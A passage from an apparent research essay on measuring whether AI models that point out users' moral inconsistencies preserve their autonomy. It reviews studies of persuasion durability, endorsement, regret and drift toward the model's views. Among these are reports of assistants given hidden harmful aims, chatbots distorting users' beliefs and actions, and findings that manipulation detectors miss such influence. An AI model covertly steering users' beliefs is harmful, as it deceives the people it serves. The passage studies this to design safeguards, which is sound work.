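The fact that the new ratings lasted doesn't settle whether the chatbot preserved participants' autonomy. A defender of the argument from persistence could reply that the ratings may have lasted because the chatbot gave good reasons and people were right to change their minds. But the reasons people heard depended on what the instructions told the chatbot to oppose. A participant who rated an act 4 heard the case for strictness, and one who rated the same act 6 heard the case for leniency. If autonomy requires independence from another's will, that selection matters even if every argument was sound. On Christman's account, it matters if participants would disown their new ratings after learning about the instructions.

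### Why fading is ambiguous too

Suppose the user decides during the conversation to stop buying factory-farmed chicken, but is buying it again a month later. Perhaps the assistant pressured her into the decision and she later returned to her own view. But she may also have forgotten a good argument, as people forget most of what they read on a screen.

Or she may have reconsidered. If she works out at home that cheap protein on a tight budget is not a minor pleasure, she has resolved the conflict herself by drawing a distinction. A safeguard that leaves room for second thoughts could make this more likely, and the retention ratio would then fall because the safeguard worked as intended.

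She may also have gone back to shopping at the same supermarket and cooking for the same family, who like chicken. In that case she may still think that buying it is wrong. A change in behaviour can fade while the change of belief lasts, so a follow-up should ask about both. In another of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to an AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. People may have stopped caring about the charity, or they may have cared as much as before but wanted to keep the money.

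Researchers can separate some of these cases by asking the user whether she remembers the conflict, what she thinks about it now and what has changed since. She may make up an explanation after the fact, but her answers still help distinguish a user who can give a reason, such as her budget, from one who doesn't remember the conflict.

Outside experiments, people talk to the same assistant repeatedly. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to a language model once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial position. The ratings showed what the researchers call inertia, which suggests that many people kept their original opinions despite repeated counterarguments.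 We can't tell from how long they held out whether they had good reasons for those opinions or were just stubborn.

Every participant in that study talked to a model, so the study can't provide a retention ratio. It did find that people who trusted language models more were more susceptible to changing their opinions. Trust can last much longer than a conversation, and so could a view that depends on it. If the assistant brings up the chicken again in a later conversation before the follow-up, researchers will be measuring the effect of two flags, so they should prevent this or record how often it happens.

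### What a follow-up can establish

Durability helps rule out the possibility that people only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, which Hackenburg and colleagues argue is hard to reconcile with effects that persist for months. A follow-up also helps show how much harm an assistant could do, because steering a user's view of chicken for an afternoon harms her less than steering what she eats for the next year.

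A higher retention ratio does not necessarily mean a better safeguard. If the assistant tells users to take their time, many may leave the conflict open at first and settle it days later. The effect on the share of users who have changed position might then be 5 percentage points straight after the conversation and 15 points a month later, giving a retention ratio of 3. The ratio would be high because users made up their minds after the first measurement, not because the assistant made their beliefs more durable. A study should therefore record each user's resolution at both times.

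If a user's change of belief has lasted, researchers have something to investigate. They can check the transcript for false claims and the developer's instructions for a hidden aim, then show the user what they found and ask whether she still approves of the change.

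## Endorsement and regret after a delay

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, on later consideration, of a changed view or of how it changed. A user can keep a view for years without approving of it, so researchers have to measure endorsement by asking her some time after the conversation. Her answer will depend on how they word the question and what they tell her first.

### Four questions for the user

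Frankfurt asked whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, and Christman asked whether she would repudiate a trait in light of how she came by it. Neither wrote survey questions, so researchers have to. Suppose the user gave up factory-farmed chicken after an assistant pointed out her inconsistency. A month later, a study could ask her:

1. Do you still think it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken?
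2. Are you glad you came to think so?
3. Now that you have reread the conversation and know what the assistant was doing, do you accept that it influenced you in that way?
4. If you could have your old view and your old habits back at no cost, would you take them?

If a user still holds the new view after the delay, we know only that the change lasted. She may wish she could be rid of the view, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict wishes to be rid of his craving. For example, she may feel guilty when she buys meat and wish she didn't.

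Asking whether she is glad is only a rough test of Frankfurt's condition. She may be sorry she ever thought about how chickens live, because shopping used to be easier, and still want those thoughts to govern what she buys. Whether she is glad of the view and whether she wants it to guide her are both worth asking, because a user who wants its guidance but isn't glad of it has probably lost something by adopting it.

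The question about the transcript follows Christman. Researchers should show the user the conversation, the developer's instructions and any false claims they have found, then ask whether any of this makes her want to drop the view.

Offering to reverse a change helps check whether a participant is keeping it out of inertia. She may have told her friends that she gave up chicken, for example, and be embarrassed to start eating it again. The offer works badly for beliefs, because almost anyone who still thinks that buying chicken is wrong will refuse to return to a view she considers mistaken. It works better for habits, which researchers can help her reverse. If she took chicken off her weekly grocery order, they could offer to put it back.

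A shopping experiment in *RLHS* (2025) shows how much it can add to tell people how their choice turned out and give them a real chance to reverse it. The researchers trained one chatbot to earn good ratings at the end of a conversation, and another to earn them after a simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then used one of the two chatbots to shop for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as an 8K screen. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

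| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after | Rating after learning the facts | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the end of the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. A user who has changed her mind about chicken may never make such a discovery, because no later fact will show that she chose wrongly. The closest equivalent is learning something about the conversation, for instance that the assistant made up a figure or had instructions to raise only conflicts about meat.

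### Approving of the view and approving of the influence

Content endorsement means that the user approves of her changed view, and process endorsement means that she approves of how it changed. Suppose a user gave up chicken because the assistant told her a moving story about a worker on a chicken farm. She later learns that the assistant invented the worker, but by then she has read about the farms herself and is sure she was right to stop. She endorses the content but not the process.

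The user can also regret her decision after a conversation with every safeguard. Suppose she decides to give up her principle instead, and a month later thinks this was a convenient excuse. She dislikes the decision but has no complaint about the assistant, which left her alone to make it.

Process endorsement is the better test of safeguards, because safeguards are meant to change how the assistant influences people. Content endorsement also depends on whether the new view is good and suits the user's life. An assistant that lied to people until they adopted a view they came to love would score well on content, while one that left people free could score lower because some of them would make mistakes.

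People forgive a lot about a process when they like its result, which makes their endorsement of the process hard to interpret. One way to address this is to ask the user about the same method used to argue for the opposite conclusion: "Would you accept an assistant persuading people in this way that buying cheap chicken is fine?" If she accepts the method in her own case but objects to it in this one, she is probably endorsing the conclusion she reached rather than the method.

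### When to ask, who should ask, and whom

A few minutes after the conversation, the user may still be upset or relieved, and she hasn't had to live with her decision. After a year, she will have forgotten most of the conversation, and many other things will have influenced her. According to *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on patients facing fertility decisions, some researchers think regret changes over time and recommend measuring immediate and delayed regret separately. It makes sense to measure endorsement the same way. Asking after a month and again after six months would give any momentary pressure time to wear off and show whether endorsement lasts.

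Rereading the transcript complicates this schedule because it shows the user the inconsistency a second time. Researchers should therefore ask whether she still holds the view, and whether she is glad the AI pointed out the inconsistency, before showing her any of the transcript. If they plan to ask again at six months, they should withhold the transcript from some randomly chosen users until those users have answered again.

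Neither the company that built the assistant nor anyone who knows which version the user talked to should ask the follow-up questions. A written form is safer than a chatbot. Chopra and colleagues' interviewers moved people's views partly through which reasons they asked for, so a chatbot that asks the user only why she is glad could produce the approval it is supposed to record.

Researchers also need to ask users who kept their view whether they endorse it. A user who still buys chicken may have been about to stop when the assistant irritated her into defending it, and she may later wish she had changed. Answers from these users also provide a baseline, since people disapprove of some of their own views even when nobody has challenged them. A study can then report unendorsed change, the changes of view that people later disapprove of, as a share of everyone it randomised. A share of only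 the people who changed can mislead if safeguards affect who changes.

### Approval that the influence produced

The main objection to all four questions is that the user's approval may be another effect of the influence she is supposed to be judging. Someone who has been talked into a view usually thinks well of it, because thinking well of a view is part of being talked into it.

One way this could happen is through dissonance reduction. The user has spent a month eating lentils and has argued with her family about it. It would be unpleasant to conclude that she did this for nothing, so she has a motive to decide that she was right. This could bias a comparison in favor of plain flags. If they make people more uncomfortable than safeguarded flags do, they may also make people work harder to justify whatever they decided, and so produce more approval.

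Memory can have a similar effect. People tend to remember the option they chose as better than it was and those they rejected as worse, which psychologists call choice-supportive memory. A user might come to think she never really believed her old view, or remember the assistant as gentler than it was. Researchers can guard against both by recording how strongly she holds her views before the conversation, and by showing her the transcript before asking her about the process.

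The most unsettling evidence comes from choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for a different one. In the first experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes showed them the face they had rejected as if they had picked it. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred that face.

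*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on political opinions, run twice at a Swedish university, with 140 people and then with 232. On a tablet, participants rated how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as moving control of schools from local to national government. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to disagree. Half of the participants only read out and confirmed each answer, while the other half also explained their reasons.

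Participants could correct any answer they thought was wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They accepted the rest as their own. The experimenter asked some participants to explain these answers, and they gave reasons. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

The answers that the tablet altered moved toward the false position by about 13 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 12 in the second, compared with the unaltered answers. After a week the shifts were about 5 and 7 points. These averages include the answers that people corrected, which hardly moved. Among the altered answers that people accepted, 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of the unaltered ones. These people had seen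 a false record of their views, without any argument or evidence for the false position.

Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that giving reasons made the change larger. Their pooled estimates imply that a week later, people who accepted an altered answer and only confirmed it had moved about 10 points, while people who also explained it had moved about 20. But people who had to explain an answer were more likely to catch the alteration, by about ten percentage points. The altered answers they still accepted may therefore have been the ones they cared least about, which would be easier to shift. Across all altered answers, including those people corrected, explaining added only about 3 points immediately afterward, and the effect was not statistically significant in either experiment. It is still prudent to have the user rate her approval before she explains it.

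*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies and then justify their choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One person chose a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus, but then praised the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

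Few people have strong feelings about which of two chatbot replies is better, so we shouldn't expect users to be this careless about their own ethics. Strandberg and colleagues found that people were more likely to correct an altered answer if they had been confident in it. In Wu's experiment, nine people reported no swaps at the time but described them in a questionnaire afterward. They may have noticed and kept quiet, or worked it out later. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a complaint as approval, and should ask users directly whether anything seemed wrong.

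These experiments suggest that a flag could change a user's view by misstating it. An assistant that points out an inconsistency starts by telling the user what she said. If she wrote that animals shouldn't suffer needlessly, and the assistant reports that she thinks animals shouldn't suffer for minor pleasures, she may accept the stronger principle as her own and defend it. Researchers should check every flag against the user's own words and count a misstatement as a fault even if she never objected to it.

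Neither experiment shows that later approval is worthless, because nobody asked participants whether they were glad of their new opinions, and Strandberg and colleagues revealed the trick only after the last rating. Researchers could easily add a step in which participants learn what the tablet did and then rate the proposals again. If they went back to their original answers, that would suggest an informed review can undo this kind of influence. If they kept the new ones, we would have good reason to distrust even the question about the transcript.

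### Which self should judge?

If researchers discount the user's approval because the conversation shaped it, they could instead ask her before the conversation what kinds of influence she would accept. But her earlier self was influenced too. She grew up eating chicken every Sunday, and supermarkets have advertised it to her all her life. Her later self has also had one conversation with an assistant and a month of talking to friends. If researchers turned to a third judge, such as the user in ten years' time, someone could ask what influenced that judge. Frankfurt's theory has the same problem, since we can always ask whether a person endorses her second-order desires, and then whether she endorses that endorsement.

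To study safeguards, researchers need to find out whether the user's approval depends on something specific that they can change, such as the user hearing only one side. They don't need to find a self that nothing has influenced, which no study can do.

Before asking a user who stopped buying chicken whether she approves, researchers could have her read the strongest argument for buying it, written by someone who believes that argument. Users who went on buying chicken would read the strongest argument against. If she still approves, it isn't because she never heard the other side. But the reading is also an attempt to persuade her. A user who wavers may have had a badly founded view, or she may just agree with whatever she read last. So researchers should have some users, chosen at random, answer without reading anything, and should ask the others again a few weeks later.

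Researchers can also vary how they introduce the transcript that users review. One introduction might say that the assistant helped the user notice something, and another that it tried to change the user's mind. Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose that users are randomly assigned to an introduction, and that 80% approve after the friendly one and 55% after the critical one (these numbers are invented). A study that used only the friendly introduction would report 80% approval, but only between 35% and 55% of users would approve whichever introduction they read. The share can't be above 55% because the other 45% wouldn't approve after the critical introduction. It can't be below 35% because 20% wouldn't approve after the friendly introduction and 45% wouldn't after the critical one, which adds up to at most 65% of users even if the two groups don't overlap.

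Researchers could also show the transcript to people who began with the same two views but never talked to the assistant, and ask whether they would accept that kind of influence. If the user accepts it and most of them don't, her approval may be a product of the conversation. She might still be right, since she knows what the conversation was like. But if the gap between users' and outsiders' approval is much wider after plain flags than after safeguarded ones, researchers have a reason not to take the approval of plain-flag users at face value.

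None of this proves that a user's approval is her own, because an assistant could change her so thoroughly that she would approve after any argument and under any description. That is hard to imagine after one exchange about chicken but more plausible after a year of daily conversations.

### Regret as a separate measure

A user can endorse a decision and still regret it, because endorsement is a judgment and regret is a feeling. She may approve of her decision to stop buying chicken but regret it every time her children complain about dinner. Researchers should therefore measure regret separately instead of treating it as the opposite of endorsement.

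The usual instrument is the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003 for patients who had made a medical decision. It has five statements, which people answer on five steps from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with more points for more regret, and the score is the average. Here is how a user might answer about her decision to give up chicken:

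| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Disagree | 25 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Neither | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly disagree | 0 |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree | 25 |

Her score is 25. Researchers usually count only scores above 25 as high regret, so she falls just short.

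The scale's reliability varies. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* cites Cronbach's alphas from 0.81 to 0.92, which are good for five items. But *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* found an alpha of only 0.40 in its own sample. A study of flags would have to check reliability again, especially because users who left the conflict open may not know what "the choice" refers to.

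#### Regret over the outcome and regret over the process

According to *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, theories of regret describe two sources. People can blame themselves for deciding badly, or they can learn that another choice would have turned out better. A user who decided carefully might regret giving up chicken because her grocery bill went up. Another user might be happy with her new diet but regret letting a chatbot hurry her.

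Only regret over the process is directly relevant to the safeguards, and none of the five statements covers it. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* describes a version for patients' relatives that includes wishing the patient had taken more time to decide. Nobody had validated that version. For flags, the statements could be "I wish I had taken more time" and "I wish I had thought about this without the assistant."

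Regret differs from disappointment partly because it involves self-blame, so a user who finds out that the assistant manipulated her may feel little regret. She may think she did nothing wrong and be furious with the assistant. A study should therefore ask about resentment as well as regret.

#### Why low regret is weak evidence

Most people who fill in the scale may report hardly any regret. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 61% of the 136 patients reported none. If users answered similarly after a plain flag, safeguards could lower the scores of only the other 39%, so even a very good safeguard would look useless.

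The scale can produce higher scores when a decision is hard and people suffer from the result. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* surveyed 1,373 people in Canada about their most difficult decision, such as whether to have surgery. Their average score was 28.8, and half scored above 25. Changing one's mind about supermarket chicken is probably more like the throat injection than like these decisions.

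The same things that produce approval can also hide regret. A user feels no regret if she has persuaded herself that she was right or never learns that the assistant misled her. She can regret her choice only if she can imagine a better one, so a good safeguard might increase regret. An assistant that names all four resolutions gives her three alternatives to think about afterward, while an assistant that names only one gives her none.

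Regret can also rise for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* reports an association between regret and feeling torn over a decision, and an AI that successfully points out an inconsistency will make the user feel torn for a while. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people prepared and analysed data with guidance that researchers attributed to an AI, an expert, a group of analysts or nobody. Median regret over relying on the guidance was 5.0 when people thought it came from an AI, 3.5 when they had no source, and 2.0 for both the expert and the group. This effect of the source wouldn't bias a comparison between two versions of the same assistant, but it is a reason not to compare users' regret with that of people who talked to a human counsellor.

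Asking people to imagine their regret is no substitute for waiting to measure it. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants read a story about an employee and filled in the scale as if they were that employee, so their answers are evidence only of what people expect to regret. Similarly, a user who has just decided to give up chicken can only predict whether she will regret it, because she hasn't yet cooked a meal without it.

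### Regret in conversations with assistants

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, measured regret after people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for five daily conversations, and analysed the 992 who finished. One chatbot had a memory of the earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user from a survey, and one had no information about the user. At the end, participants reported how much they regretted the information they had shared or the decisions they had made during the study.

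Regret did not differ significantly between the groups. It was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the survey profile, and 0.08 higher with the memory, than with the chatbot that had no information about the user. The margin of error for the survey profile includes an increase of almost 0.3, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest effect. We also can't use the trial to determine how much people regret taking advice from an AI, since all three groups took it.

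The result is harder to interpret because people answered the question right after the fifth conversation, before they had seen much of what their decisions would lead to and before a debriefing told them which chatbot they had used. At the debriefing, they could ask the researchers to delete all their data, which let them reverse at least their sharing of information without penalty. Akbulut and colleagues report removing one person's data on request, and that person had not completed the study.

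People also express regret without anyone asking. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such regret in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, on the potential for Claude to give the user false beliefs, make moral judgments for her, or take over decisions that depend on her values.

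If the potential for distortion was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs that it had happened. For beliefs, these included acting on something false. For judgments and actions, they included regret or resentment, such as a user writing that she couldn't believe she had listened. The model's severity ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale.

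The model flagged signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). It flagged no distorted moral judgments. Summaries of the conversations describe users who sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. Some wrote "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Those users rejected both what they had done and how they had come to do it.

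Users with distorted beliefs mostly responded differently. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies or hidden surveillance, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held these beliefs, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. If asked, they would have said they still held the view and were glad of it. We can't know how they would have answered after an informed review.

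Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with at least moderate potential for any of the distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where the model found distorted judgments or actions, partly because it often identified those cases by the user's regret. The ratings support the worry about approval soon after the conversation, but they don't measure what the same users thought a month later.

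These rates probably underestimate how often Claude distorts what people think or do. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, and someone who regrets sending a message the next morning has little reason to go back and tell the assistant. This also limits what we can conclude from their finding no distorted moral judgments, because people may take much longer to regret a change in their values than to regret sending a text message.

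In these conversations, the users who regretted their messages had mostly asked Claude what to say, and those who wanted moral verdicts had asked for them. A flag, by contrast, raises a question the user didn't ask, so she may be more suspicious of it or less prepared for it. A trial can find out by writing to every participant a month later, including those who never opened the assistant again.

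## Drift toward the model's own views

Drift is the movement of users' conclusions toward the model's view. If autonomy means independence from another's will, drift is the outcome to measure. Users can't report influence they never noticed, but researchers can look for it by checking whether users' conclusions depend on the model's view.

Users can change their minds without drifting toward the model's views. A flag might lead half of them to reconsider factory-farmed chicken simply because they had never compared their two statements. That isn't drift if they would have reached the same conclusions whatever the model's views were. A flag that changes few minds can still produce drift if nearly all of those changes follow the model's views.

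### Randomising the model's view

To separate drift from other movement, researchers can build two versions of the assistant that differ only in the view the model holds. Both run on the same model, raise the same conflict and use the same safeguards. One has instructions to hold that buying factory-farmed chicken is wrong, and the other has instructions to hold that it is fine. Neither has instructions to persuade anyone. Researchers randomly assign users to a version and compare the resolutions:

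drift = share resolving in favour of the principle when the model favours it − the same share when the model opposes it

A user resolves in favour of the principle if she keeps it and accepts that buying the chicken is not fine. Suppose 60 of 100 users do this after talking to the version that disapproves of buying chicken, and 40 of 100 do it after talking to the other version. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points. The model's view very probably influenced users, but we can't tell whether it swayed a few of them or a third.

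If the true gap is 20 points, at least 20 of every 100 users would have resolved the conflict differently with the other version. The number could be higher, because users who defy the model shrink the gap by offsetting users who follow it.

Now suppose that 60 of 100 users resolve in favour of the principle with either version, compared with 10 of 100 in a group that got no flag. The flags changed the conclusions of about half the users, but there is no sign of drift. There could still be some, because the interval for the gap between the versions runs from about −14 to 14 points. Opposite influences could also cancel out, for instance if 15 users in every hundred follow the model and another 15 do the opposite because it annoys them. Researchers can look for this by measuring users' trust in AI before the conversation, then comparing the gap among trusting users with the gap among distrustful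 ones.

For each version, studies should report the share of users who reach each of the four resolutions. If the model's view is that the whole question is silly, it might lead users to leave the conflict open, and the share who resolve it in favour of the principle would reflect that only indirectly.

To test a safeguard, researchers need to run both versions with and without it. The safeguard protects independence if it makes the gap smaller, but comparing two gaps takes many more users than detecting one.

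### Finding out what the model thinks

Researchers who study an assistant as released have to find out which view its answers already support. Before the trial, they can ask it whether it is fine to buy factory-farmed chicken, but one answer is not enough. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and changing only the wording of the question. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023).

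Researchers should therefore ask many times, in new conversations, and with wordings that lean both ways, such as "Is it fine to buy it?" and "Is it wrong to buy it?" If 95% of the answers condemn buying the chicken, the model has a view that users could drift toward, but if only 55% do, it hardly has one. Some of these conversations should include a typical user's messages, because an assistant may adapt its opinion to the user. Researchers should also repeat the measurement for every new version of the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* argues that ChatGPT's ethical orientation needs investigating again because newer versions perform so differently.

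When researchers assign the view by instruction, they should also check whether the model promoted it. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave some assistants hidden aims and had people rate a small sample of the conversations. On average, raters scored the pursuit of a hidden aim at 4.5 out of 5 when the assistant had one and 1.4 when it didn't. In a study of safeguarded flags, a score of 4.5 would be a bad sign, because it would mean the assistant was promoting its assigned view.

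### Belief switch and belief shift

A user can move toward the model's view without changing sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measures both belief switches and belief shifts. A belief switch occurs when a user abandons their initial stance after reading the AI's response. A belief shift is how far a user's conviction moves toward or away from the AI's stance, whether or not they change sides.

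Wu and colleagues had 304 participants use a slider from 0% to 100% to mark how much they believed or agreed with a statement, before and after reading an AI's response. They sort the changes into five categories. The table illustrates these with invented ratings for the statement "It is fine to buy factory-farmed chicken" and a model with the opposite view.

| Category | Before | After | What happened |
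|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 80% | 35% | She changed sides, toward the model |
| Weakening | 80% | 60% | She still disagrees with the model, but less firmly |
| Reinforcement | 30% | 15% | She already agreed with the model and now agrees more |
| Unchanged | 80% | 80% | Nothing |
| Deviation | 80% | 90% | She moved away from the model |

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same assistant. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes overall. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs, but they led fewer people to switch. A study that counted only switches would underestimate the influence of an assistant that sounds highly confident.

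Deviations were surprisingly common, often because people misread the AI's position. A study of flagged inconsistencies should end by asking users what they think the assistant's view was. Researchers should still keep users who get this wrong in the main comparison, since a model can influence people who never identify its view.

For flagged inconsistencies, the slider should allow a 50% rating. Wu and colleagues blocked that rating so that everyone had to take a side, but it may be the right one for a user who leaves the conflict open. A shift toward the model's view isn't enough to prove drift, because extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate the same thing again. Researchers can correct for this by comparing shifts between users who got versions of the model with opposite views.

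### Three assistants with instructions not to advocate

Telling a model not to share its opinions may not prevent it from influencing people. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults and three real dilemmas that people had posted online. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner was happy.

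Participants wrote advice on each dilemma, then filled in a values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in 19 short descriptions. Rahman and colleagues calculated how much weight each person gave personal values, such as achievement, power and independence, compared with social values, such as security, tradition and concern for others.

Participants considered the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a conversation of up to ten minutes. Another 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers told the assistants to act as thinking partners and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the question. Every conversation opened with the same scripted question, so that the model wouldn't start by agreeing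 with the participant.

People who talked to an assistant moved more toward personal values than people who read the text. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). Most of the difference came from people giving higher priority to achievement and power. Their raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

After the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was significant. The shift had largely disappeared within one task, which gives some support to the safeguard of recording the user's answer the next day. However, the third dilemma was also new, so the shift may have faded because the subject changed rather than because time passed, and it might return if someone went back to the dilemma she had discussed. Changes in moral judgments may also last longer than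 changes in these ratings, since those caused by the covert moral-persuasion chatbot lasted two weeks.

A shift that fades quickly can still matter if the user decides while it lasts. Rahman and colleagues did not score which action people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift affected their advice.

Participants rated the assistants on seven qualities, including response quality, likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, and every assistant scored above the midpoint on all seven. Together, the ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's views moved, which was not statistically significant. With 150 people, the study could have missed a weak link, but even then the ratings would be a poor guide to how much an assistant had moved someone's views.

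Rahman and colleagues also tested whether people borrowed from their conversations with the model and whether they became more like each other. People's advice resembled their own conversation more than it resembled another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but this borrowing didn't explain who shifted. Neither the advice nor the direction of people's values became detectably more alike. Researchers who checked only whether users copied the model or came to agree with each other could have missed the shift.

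People in the experiment shifted in a common direction, but that doesn't prove they drifted toward the models' views. Rahman and colleagues think the shift most likely started with the models' own values, because earlier audits found that commercial models lean toward the values of Western, educated and rich populations. But they did not randomise the models' values, and people in the conversation groups spent about four minutes longer on the task. Thinking longer about a tempting job offer may itself make people care more about success. To test this, researchers could give one AI thinking partner the view that family obligations come first and another the view that ambition does. If both moved people toward ambition, the models' values would be a poor explanation.

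### Influence that users miss

Krügel and colleagues randomised whether people read an answer from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked for their verdict on one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge. In both versions, people's verdicts moved toward the advice they had read, and in the bridge version the advice changed the majority verdict.

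Even so, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. When the researchers asked what that judgment would have been, the answers still differed according to the advice, in most cases by about as much as the actual judgments did. Participants apparently couldn't discount the advice's influence even when asked to. They were readier to believe that it influenced others, as only 67% thought other participants would have made the same judgment without it.

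The ChatGPT of 2022 is obsolete, and participants read a transcript instead of having a conversation. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 people who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was. People who remember advice may be the ones who took it seriously, so the effect on everyone who read it could be smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a follow-up study of 1,925 people, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. The advice did not affect every decision, and it had less influence on those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, whether or not they trusted AI.

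People may also misjudge how strongly something influenced them. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one (d = 0.57), although the biased algorithm had made them more biased by as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate. If users of an assistant make the same mistake, their answers to "Did the assistant influence you?" will partly depend on how good they thought its advice was.

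Writing assistants can influence people's opinions through the text they suggest. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's view, and significantly more likely to say afterward that they held that view.

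Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman led a replication published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that it covered more contested topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Naaman told the outlet that few people realise a chatbot is pushing them toward a view. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the autocomplete suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change. The researchers attribute this to people adopting biased views that they write down themselves.

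If an assistant asks a user how she would resolve an inconsistency and offers tappable replies such as "You're right, I should stop buying it," she may adopt a view because she has sent it. Researchers should have users write their own answers, or offer a reply for each of the four resolutions in random order.

Reading the transcripts won't reliably reveal influence that users miss. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or loneliness. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on AI, and others had a hidden aim meant to benefit people. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief.

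The researchers then scored every conversation with four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and only weakly (0.14). This is a slightly imperfect test of the methods because it measured total movement in either direction rather than drift. But the persuasiveness rating did no better when the researchers took direction into account (0.10). How manipulative a passage is doesn't reliably show how much it will change a reader's beliefs, so finding no manipulation in a transcript can't replace comparing users' conclusions.

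### What disclosure can do

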